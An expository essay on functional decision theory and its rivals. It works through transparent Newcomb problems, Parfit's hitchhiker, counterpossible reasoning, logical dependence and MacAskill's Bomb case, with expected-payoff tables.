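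An agent following FDT takes one box. Her graph contains two nodes for the output of her decision function, one for each thing she might see. The forecast determines whether the box is full, and this determines which of the two outputs controls her act. Since she sees a full box, she sets the output for a full box. If the predictor errs, that output may not control her act, so she also needs *q*, her probability of taking both boxes if she were to see an empty one. With a 99% accurate predictor, her two options come to:

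One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

Taking one box is better by at least $979,010 whatever the value of *q*. In fact *q* should be 1. The predictor considers only how she would respond to a full box, so if she sees an empty one, she can take the $1,000 without affecting the forecast. The same formulas give the value of every complete decision rule:

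| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

This reasoning is strange because she can see the million while she does it. When she supposes that she takes both boxes, she imagines that she would probably be looking at an empty box instead. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor modelled these same thoughts about a full box, and that they helped determine whether the box would be full. They accept that most people think she should take both boxes. A large part of the dispute about their theory is over whether it can be rational to give up a gain that one can see.

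They compare the case with *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent who values her survival at $1,000,000 is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a causalist sees nothing to gain by paying, and neither does an evidentialist, who already knows that she has survived. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them there.

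Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to taking one transparent box, and calculating the expected payoffs confirms this. If a rescue is worth $1,000,000, an agent who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who would not pay can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 less than the figure in the table for an agent who makes the corresponding choice and takes the $1,000 when the second box is empty, and because this difference is constant, it doesn't affect the choice.

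Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one description draws attention to the money on the table and the other to death in the desert. They add that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If people would pay for that reason, their intuition is little evidence about decision theory, because the agent in these problems is supposed to care only about the stated payoffs. The two intuitions are inconsistent, but a causalist can resolve the conflict by refusing to pay.

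### The decision rule as a node

MacDermott and colleagues provide graphs in which an agent can intervene on her decision rule directly. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an arrow into it from a second node, its *mechanism*, whose value fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism of the forecast, because how the predictor forecasts depends on the kind of agent it faces. The graph then needs no separate node for her predisposition. In the transparent version, another arrow runs from the forecast to the act, since she sees the result before she chooses.

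In this graph, a causalist still intervenes on the act and an evidentialist still conditions on it, but an agent following FDT intervenes on the rule. She also leaves out her observations when she calculates expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues call this *updatelessness*, after Dai's theory, and show that an agent takes one box only if she makes both changes to CDT. If she sees the full box and chooses a rule but still conditions on what she sees, the box is full in all her calculations, and a rule of taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000. If she ignores what she sees but still intervenes on her act, taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more than taking one, because the act has no influence on the forecast.

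An agent can condition, intervene in a graph of physical causes, or intervene in a graph that also has logical ones. She can do each of these in an "updateful" or an updateless way, which gives six theories:

| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and her observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
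| CDT | Intervenes on the act in a physical graph; conditions on her observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on the act in a logical graph; conditions on her observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
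| FDT | Intervenes on the rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT (another name for policy-CDT) supports the idea that ordinary causation is enough for one-boxing. The agent's rule physically influences the forecast, so she can take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without any logical arrows. She could learn what she needs to know from a randomised trial in which the experimenter assigns rules instead of acts and the predictor then studies the people who received them.

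An agent who considers only ordinary causal effects defects against her twin in the prisoner's dilemma, even if she chooses a rule rather than an act. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, two programs have the same source code, which compiles into the same rule for both. A physical intervention on one program's rule changes the compiled result in that program only, so its twin behaves as before and defecting is better. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so both programs act alike and cooperating is better. An agent who conditions on her act or her rule also cooperates, since either is evidence about her twin. Updatelessness makes no difference because neither program observes anything before it chooses.

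The difference between a predictor and a twin is less clear than the table suggests, because it depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor inspects the rule already in place inside the agent, that rule is a physical cause of the forecast. If it instead compiles a copy from the agent's source code and watches what the copy does, the agent's rule and the copy's rule are two effects of the same code, as they are for the twins. Changing the agent's rule would then leave the copy as it was, and policy-CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

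The agent could instead intervene on the source code, and she would then take one box. But the twins also share their source code, so the same intervention would make her cooperate, and neither case would require logical arrows. A causalist who moves the intervention from the act back to its causes therefore has to say where to stop, because the rule and the code are both causes of the act and the graph doesn't show which of them the agent is choosing.

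Updateful FDT is one of two less familiar theories in the remaining rows. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier discussion of it, though they see some similarity to Spohn's proposal. To build its graph, they reverse the arrow between the rule and the act, reasoning that choosing an act logically affects what one's rule is. Updateful FDT agrees with EDT throughout the table, but they expect the two to disagree about XOR blackmail, in which an agent can pay $1,000 to receive good news about termites.

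Updateless EDT agrees with FDT throughout the table and needs only correlations between rules and outcomes. This is a considerable advantage, because nobody yet knows how to discover logical arrows. MacDermott and colleagues think that the two theories differ only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

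### Forecasts that the agent can prove wrong

An agent who sees a forecast before she acts may be able to make it false. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the box if it forecasts that she will take one box, without specifying what she sees. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent who takes one box if the million is missing and both boxes if it is there. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and she takes one. The predictor is wrong either way, although it is supposed to be nearly always right. The man in Damascus could also make Death's forecast false if he could read the appointment book.

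The opposite rule, on which the agent takes one box if the million is there and both if it is missing, causes a different problem. Either forecast would come true, so the story doesn't determine what even a perfect predictor would do. This rule came out best in the calculation above, which was possible only because that version specifies that she sees a full box.

The forecast influences the act because the agent sees it, and an accurate forecast must also depend on the act. These two dependencies form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that the difficulty isn't really about causation, because the contrary agent also falsifies the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where people take one box.

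Meacham avoids the problem by stipulating that agents may not follow such rules. Drescher, and Yudkowsky and Soares after him, have the predictor forecast only what the agent would do if she saw a full box. In that case the contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the forecast was correct.

MacDermott and colleagues generalize this into the principle that an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's rule and not on her act. The rule specifies in advance how she would respond to each thing she might see, so showing her the forecast doesn't change the rule. The arrows run from the rule to the forecast, then to what she sees, then to her act, and none lead back to the rule. A predictor can therefore have any level of accuracy about any rule without contradiction.

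However, observers can check only some of the forecasts. They can watch whether an agent who sees a full box leaves the $1,000 behind, but they never find out what an agent who sees an empty box would have done with a full one. Similarly, nobody can prove that a hitchhiker left in the desert would have paid. So a predictor's record alone can't establish that the predictor is 99% accurate about everyone. The agent also needs some reason to trust its method.

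## Can anything depend on the output of a computation?

A causalist who intervenes on her decision rule can take one box if the predictor inspected that rule. Intervening on the rule does not help her if the predictor ran its own copy of her program, or if a twin is running the program in another room. Functional decision theory (FDT) handles these cases by drawing an arrow in its graph from the output of a computation to everything that reflects it. To use this arrow, the agent must suppose that the computation has a different output.

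### Suppositions that could not be true

If a decision function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 necessarily equals 7,336. An agent who evaluates two-boxing under FDT asks what would happen if the same function returned "both boxes" for the same input. Her question concerns a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible.

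Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of "if A were true, C would be true". On this account, the conditional holds if C is true in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds in which C could fail, so the conditional is trivially true whatever C is. For example, if my function cannot return "both boxes", then "if my function returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" and "if my function returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would contain a million" are both true.

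Trivially true conditionals are useless for choosing. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent is certain that her function returns "one box". One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000. But because the conditionals about her function returning "both boxes" are all trivially true, each of the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem has probability 1 on that supposition. Gibbard and Harper's formula adds them up and values two-boxing at $2,002,000.

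Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reaches a similar result from how mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If supposing that a computation has a different output works the same way, FDT fails, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The misleading proofs in the five-and-ten problem rely on the same fact.

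An agent might instead imagine an impossible world that differs from ours as little as possible. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) doubts that this would give FDT the answers it needs. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he thinks a world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336 would have radically different laws, and perhaps no atoms. The agent could learn nothing about the boxes by imagining such a world.

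It is also unclear what the supposition changes. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a web page on this problem, lists several ways to read "6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336". Taken literally, it implies, by subtraction, that 0 is not 0. It could also mean that addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers, or that the numeral "1,048" stands for some other number. Similarly, "FDT recommends two-boxing" could mean that the theory uses a different procedure throughout, or that it makes an exception for this one input. Schwarz points out that the choice of reading affects the agent's decision. If supposing a different output here also changes the output in other problems, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

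### Supposing a different function

An agent might try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she ran a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because the predictor modelled her actual function, so the forecast would not change with her choice. But their argument assumes that she swaps functions only after the predictor has studied her. Schwarz asks why she can't suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents are possible, and a predictor who had studied one would probably have filled the box. She can therefore suppose a different forecast without supposing that any mathematical truth is different.

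In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm". If the phrase names the particular function the agent actually uses, that function could not have had a different output. If it means whichever function she uses, its output could have been different, because she could have used another function. Similarly, the number of planets could have been odd, even though it is eight and eight could not have been odd. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough to support FDT's advice to take one box, to smoke in the lesion problem and to stay in Damascus. The second reading also suits human beings, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

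The second reading is less helpful in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where it has the same problem as an intervention on the agent's decision rule. If one twin had used a different function, the other might still have used the original one.

Kocurek also identifies the condition under which counterpossibles return, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness. An agent meets it if she is certain that she would still be using the same function even if its output were different. People seldom meet it, but a program that can read its own source code might, and FDT was developed with artificial agents in mind.

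A participant in the online discussion *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* thinks access to source code is an advantage. An AI that knows its source code S could perhaps define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". The participant doubts that one could give a similar definition for an agent described only as a physical system. But if S does not output X, every statement follows logically from "S outputs X", so the source-code definition must restrict what counts as a consequence.

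### Making sense of the impossible

Kocurek thinks philosophers already have the materials for a solution. Some rank impossible worlds alongside possible ones by their similarity to ours. Others extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, as FDT does. On Kocurek's own approach, someone who reasons from an impossibility temporarily reinterprets the words that express it. To decide whether a counterpossible is true, she considers interpretations on which its "if" clause is true and checks whether the rest is true as well.

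He uses this approach to answer another of Schwarz's objections. An agent who supposes that her function has a different output presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms entail that the function does not have this output, so her certainties are inconsistent and her revised degrees of belief break the rules of probability. The expected utility calculation relies on those rules, and so does the proof that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce to show that FDT is a form of expected utility theory.

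Kocurek replies that the objection confuses the agent's logical vocabulary with that of the theorist describing her. An intuitionist logician, for example, does not accept that every statement is either true or false, so she may be less than certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not". A theorist can still describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities by using a separate symbol for classical negation. Similarly, an agent can suppose what she would call a contradiction while her beliefs obey the rules of probability as the theorist states them.

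She can therefore make the supposition without being incoherent, but this doesn't settle how likely she is to get the million. There are many reinterpretations of "my function returns 'both boxes'", and the predictor leaves the box empty on some of them and fills it on others. Kocurek says that context determines which are reasonable, and he acknowledges that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. He suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial which graphs or similarity rankings lead to the most utility. They would then need a way to measure success that didn't already depend on the disputed counterfactuals.

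Yudkowsky and Soares reply more practically that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They argue that an FDT agent has an easier task, because she only needs to know how things such as a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. People often notice that others are predicting them and take this into account.

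The comparison shows that people can reason about a mathematical statement without knowing whether it is true. A deliberating agent is in the same position, since she hasn't yet worked out her own output. But the mathematicians' reasoning is more like conditioning than intervening. They ask what to believe if the conjecture turns out to be false, and they would stop asking if someone proved it. An agent following FDT, by contrast, is supposed to be able to evaluate two-boxing even when she is certain that her function returns "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some FDT supporters hope to condition on logical facts instead, which would make the theory a form of direct evaluation.

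*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes that FDT could make use of the trivial truth of counterpossibles. If FDT recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing leads to a contradiction, while supposing that it recommends one-boxing does not. One could therefore find FDT's recommendation by ruling out every supposition that leads to a contradiction. The page calls this speculative and says it probably won't work. Even if it did, it could only reveal the output of a function that someone had already fully defined. FDT needs the counterpossibles earlier, to define the function by comparing how good its possible outputs would be.

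Causal decision theory (CDT) also involves impossible suppositions when an agent has exact copies. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Vivek Hebbar (2026) describes a simulator that runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and lets each copy press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press it and loses $1 if exactly one does. If she expects the other copies not to press, CDT recommends that she not press either, because she would lose $1. But identical deterministic copies cannot make different choices, so that loss could never occur. Hebbar concedes that FDT also relies on impossible suppositions, but he finds them more reasonable than this one. The case weakens the objection that only FDT needs such suppositions, though a causalist can say that hers at least change a single physical event, and that she knows how to work out the effects.

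### What is a system computing?

An agent who can reason sensibly about a different output still has to know which things in the world reflect that output. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. If minus signs have their usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then reports its negative, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks positive numbers there, it runs the same algorithm in another notation. Nothing inside the calculator settles which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, even if the predictor simulates her.

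This example is a weaker objection than it seems. Anyone who learns that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336 can predict both displays, regardless of how people abroad read the minus sign. We can therefore draw a graph with arrows from the sum to both displays without deciding whether the calculators run the same algorithm.

His other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical system carries out an algorithm if one can map the system's states onto the algorithm's steps. So many mappings are possible that part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposed that the algorithm had a different output would then have to suppose a different economy too, which could change her decision for irrelevant reasons.

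An advocate of FDT could rule out such mappings by appealing to Yudkowsky's argument about two calculators. Someone who had inspected both calculators but hadn't done the multiplication could predict their displays better once she learned the product. If someone has to watch the economy before she can construct a mapping that fits it, learning the output of FDT's algorithm would not help her predict the economy. Requiring that the output help with prediction seems sensible, but dependence would then vary with what a particular observer knows and can work out.

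Some advocates of logical counterfactuals accept this. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong describes two people who can each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. Someone who hears the first statement can treat the other person's choice as fixed, while someone who hears the second has to treat it as varying with her own. If each hears a different statement, only one of them sees their choices as linked. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about an agent's knowledge of the world than about the world itself.

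### Predictors that model nothing

The predictor may not compute anything like the agent's decision. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and that the predictor might know only the agent's nationality. It might instead know how she has chosen before, or have painted the transparent box in her favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. Any method that does slightly better than chance is enough for a Newcomb problem. On the most natural reading of FDT, these predictions are merely correlated with her choice, so she should take both boxes.

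The nationality example works only if the agent doesn't know whether she is Scottish or English. If she knew, her choice would give her no further evidence about the forecast, and she would take both boxes under evidential decision theory (EDT) too. MacAskill's point holds with that adjustment. He reports that Abram Demski suggested FDT's advocates could accept two-boxing in such cases, and Neal recommends two-boxing against statistical forecasters anyway. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. The argument from the predictor's record doesn't depend on the method, but an advocate of FDT can reply that she never relied on the record alone.

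A defender of FDT also has to distinguish prediction from mere correlation. MacAskill imagines a physical process that makes some people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this process like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, so it recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that someone looks at the process, sees whom it will lead to take one box, and puts money in those people's boxes. FDT's advocates would presumably call this person a predictor and take one box. We can also imagine intermediate cases, in which the person understands only part of what she is doing, or none of it. Somewhere in this series, a tiny physical difference changes FDT's advice.

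A sudden change of advice can be reasonable. An evidentialist switches from two boxes to one as the predictor's reliability passes 0.5005, where both options are worth the same to her. But in MacAskill's series, two-boxing may be better by $1,000 on one side of the line and one-boxing by hundreds of thousands on the other. FDT could avoid this if the strength of dependence increased gradually. The agent would then switch to one-boxing when changing her output would change the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a less accurate model means weaker dependence, but they give no general way to measure the strength of dependence.

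### Evidence for a logical arrow

With ordinary causes, an experiment can settle whether one thing depends on another. MacDermott and colleagues say that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Measuring a computation's output is easy, because one can run the program and see what it returns. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, intervening on the output would mean changing how the twins' source code compiles in every case.

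An experimenter could try this intervention on pairs of identical programs. If she alters only one program, the other behaves as before, so she finds no effect. If she alters both in the same way, they act alike, but only because she altered both. She has to decide beforehand which programs share a computation, so she can't use the trial to find out. Altering a program also makes it compute a different function and leaves the original function's output unchanged.

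When the causes are physical, observation can also help, because a causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known, and data can refute this. For example, the graph for the smoking lesion implies that if smoking is harmless, cancer would be equally common in smokers and non-smokers who have the lesion. But someone who knows all the relevant mathematics gives every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1. Any two such statements are then independent, because the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. A graph of logical facts can therefore have testable implications only for someone who doesn't yet know the facts.

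### Hebbar's logical do-operator

Hebbar starts from this kind of ignorance. In his procedure, the agent first sketches the logical graph by intuition. She then checks whether her probabilities for the statements in it show the independences that the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. If she already knows too much, she has to recover her earlier uncertainty or do without it. Hebbar suggests three ways:

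- She can use a model of the world that gives joint probabilities to logical facts and can forget some of them.
- She can use a logical inductor, the simulated market for mathematical statements, and go back to a time before it settled the question.
- She can compare arguments instead of probabilities, and count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of one helps her write a proof of the other.

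The third method works even if she already knows the facts. Hebbar would extend it from proofs to less rigorous arguments, since people are often confident of a statement without having proved it. A reader objected that the method seems to detect only positive dependence, because having a proof of one statement can't make another harder to prove. Two statements can also be negatively dependent, such as "the agent takes both boxes" and "the predictor fills the opaque box".

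Once she has a graph, the agent needs a logical do-operator. When she intervenes in an ordinary causal graph, she has nothing to forget, because the effects of her act are in the future and she can't have observed them. In a logical graph, she may already have observed something that depends on her output. A hitchhiker who has reached the city, for example, has observed the result of the driver's forecast. Hebbar therefore distinguishes four operations:

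| | Keeps observations of what depends on the output | Forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts arrows into the output | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| Leaves those arrows in place | Refuses to pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver |

To pay the driver without an earlier commitment, the agent has to use one of the operations on the right. Hebbar is unsure which is better. The operations give different results in a version of XOR blackmail where the agent has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no effect on whether she dies. She keeps her $10 if she cuts the arrows and burns it if she leaves them in place. Hebbar notes that an agent may never be able to prove such a statement unless the two events are logically connected.

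Leong also has the agent forget things, but his method doesn't need a do-operator. The agent erases information until each of her options is consistent with what remains, then picks the best consistent story. In the five-and-ten problem, she forgets that she maximises utility and remembers only that she takes the $5 with some probability and the $10 otherwise. She can then compare the two bills without contradicting herself. But someone has to choose what she forgets. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast can vary with her choice only if she erases it. Leong presents the method as informal and leaves general techniques for choosing what to erase to future work.

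Hebbar's procedure has another drawback, which arises because FDT counts what several copies of an agent do as the result of one decision. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake an agent once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. On one common view, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. If she also reasons that a decision to bet on tails will win twice, she counts the second waking twice and accepts odds of four to one. To prevent this, Hebbar doesn't let her update on observations, though she may still learn from logical arguments. She must then treat working out a sum in her head differently from reading it off a calculator, a distinction he calls arbitrary and ugly.

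### Testing the procedure on a rough predictor

A simple case shows how much the choice of operation matters. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem can reproduce only the first step of the agent's reasoning, in which she judges whether the argument for one-boxing or two-boxing is stronger. The predictor forecasts whichever choice that step favours. The agent then has second thoughts, which reverse her choice 10% of the time, whatever the first step favoured. Before she starts reasoning, she thinks the first step is equally likely to favour either choice.

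Her intuitive sketch might have an arrow from her output to the forecast, which is how Yudkowsky drew an imperfect predictor. This sketch fails Hebbar's check. Her second thoughts affect her output, so if her output affected the forecast, her second thoughts should be correlated with the forecast, but they aren't, because the predictor ignores them. The corrected graph has arrows from the first step to both the forecast and her output, and an arrow from her second thoughts only to her output.

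| How the agent evaluates her options | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into her output | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Leaves the arrows in place | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Sets the result of the first step instead | $1,000,100 | $900 |

If she cuts the arrows, the box is full with probability 0.5 whatever she supposes, so she takes both boxes. She would still take both if second thoughts reversed only one choice in a million. But if the predictor reproduced all her reasoning, a single node would represent both her output and the forecast, so she would take one box. So MacAskill's sudden change of advice occurs here too, even though the graph has passed its test.

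She could intervene on the first step, since she and the predictor have it in common. She would then strongly favour one-boxing, as the last row of the table shows. But she would need a reason to treat an early step in her reasoning, rather than the conclusion, as what she is choosing. By the time she has second thoughts, that step is over, and a causalist would say it is now as fixed as the contents of the box.

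If she leaves the arrows in place, she takes one box without having to explain this, because her output is then evidence about the first step, and so about the forecast. But the same operation makes her burn the $10 in Hebbar's version of XOR blackmail, and he describes it as a variant of EDT.

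## By what standard should a decision theory be judged?

An agent who can't tell which logical arrows belong in her graph might instead choose a decision theory by its results. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers therefore ask anyone who calls two-boxing rational, "Why ain'cha rich?" The dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes Arif Ahmed, who holds that one-boxing will make us rich as surely as water will wet us.

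### The argument from greater winnings

Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people with $1,000,000 each | 10 people with $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people with nothing | 990 people with $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers point out that they end up richer on average. Causal decision theorists again compare only people whose boxes had the same contents, among whom two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), and James Joyce therefore answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. A typical one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, and a typical two-boxer took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing. Joyce holds that we shouldn't think less of someone for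 being in a situation that penalises rational people.

If the predictor just happens to favour one side, another predictor should be able to favour the other. Lewis considers a predictor who leaves a million for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of evidential decision theory (EDT), and finds that this story contradicts itself. Once the agent believes that the predictor rewards a certain choice in advance, making that choice is good news, so it is rational under EDT. In the blog post *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz describes a set-up that comes close to rewarding two-boxers. Each copy of an agent in an endless line faces a Newcomb problem, but first receives a sum that depends on whether the previous copy took both boxes.

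This asymmetry has a simple explanation, though an evidentialist may count it in her favour. Jeffrey's formula estimates the average winnings of people who perform an act. Ranking acts by these averages amounts to applying EDT to a population, so EDT is bound to do well, at least when each person makes a single choice. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude instead that the symptom of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it. By this measure, a million that the predictor has already supplied presumably doesn't count as wealth the one-boxer created.

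Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) can't rely on the raw averages either, because they recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem. In the population described earlier, smokers averaged $207,000 and abstainers $794,000, yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that smoking achieves more utility. They measure how well an agent would do on average if she faced the problem repeatedly, and adopting a different theory would not change how often she had the lesion. Their standard therefore already distinguishes what a choice affects from what accompanies it. A causalist will accept this distinction and ask why the contents of the opaque box count as something the choice affects.

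### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would prosper if a predictor paid people for using it. We already know this theory is bad because it does poorly in most other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion similarly discredits EDT. But they say FDT has no such record of failure, so a causalist who complains that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality is assuming that one-boxing is irrational.

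Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that Newcomb's predictor is unfair. Informally, they call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A mind reader who pays people for following EDT is unfair by this standard, as is one who pays them now for what they would do in some other problem. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects the agent to make, however she arrives at it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems, and report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse than a rival theory.

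Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how people act, yet the FDT agent always loses, while people who follow other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her results with those of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. However, they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

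Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous too. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind causalists care about, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT wins in many fair problems, but thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

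He also offers a case where FDT seems to lose. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so under FDT he has children and is miserable. A CDT follower with the same father has no children and a better life.

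A reader replied that if every generation reasons this way, there must have been a first ancestor whose existence did not depend on the choice, and who therefore had no reason to make himself miserable. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and son to be fallible, and that he still saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. Which theory does better depends on whose theory we vary. The son does better with CDT if only he changes his theory, but if his father changes too, the son probably never exists, which is worse by the son's own values. Which comparison is fair depends on whether two people who run the same decision function can get different outputs from it, and that is part of the dispute between FDT and CDT.

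### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill proposes a much weaker requirement, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under it, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. He then describes a case in which FDT violates this requirement.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take Left. It errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. It wrote her a note explaining that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never face another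 predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

Both CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left because, if her decision function returned "Left" on seeing the bomb, the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and the box would have been empty. The table below shows what happens to agents with each disposition.

| | Would take Left on seeing the bomb | Would take Right on seeing the bomb |
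|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | No bomb; she takes Left for nothing | Bomb; she pays $100 |
| Predictor wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Bomb; she burns to death | No bomb; she takes Left for nothing |

Before she sees anything, she can expect a better result if she is disposed to take Left, unless she values avoiding this death at more than about $10²⁶. Once she sees the bomb, she knows that taking Left will kill her. MacAskill considers the recommendation to take Left much less plausible than the worst recommendations that critics have found in CDT or EDT.

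The table assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left. As a reader of the critique pointed out, MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw two safe boxes, the prediction depended only on what the agent would do when Left was safe. She could then take Left when it was empty and Right when it held a bomb, as FDT recommends. The objection therefore works only if the predictor tested her response to the bomb.

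It also doesn't help FDT to say that nobody is ever completely certain of anything, because, as MacAskill answers, a similar principle would cover near certainty. A better reply to Guaranteed Payoffs is that it also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem once the agent has reached the city. Anyone who thinks it rational for her to pay, for reasons other than moral ones, already rejects the principle. Bomb illustrates how badly an agent who rejects it can fare.

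### Before or after the evidence

In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski defends choosing Left. He says Wei Dai's updateless theory is best in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. He argues that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a method for predictably putting agents into it. That method determines how likely each scenario was, and he thinks we should judge agents by how well they do under the method as a whole. In Bomb, the method hardly ever puts an agent who would take Left in front of a bomb.

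MacAskill finds it implausible to judge a choice by probabilities the agent has since revised. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and learned that she prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs avocado is the better choice, yet she should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by those beliefs was to order whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer. Judging policies this way still lets an agent use what she learns, and it differs from ordinary updating only when something else depends on how she would respond to the evidence.

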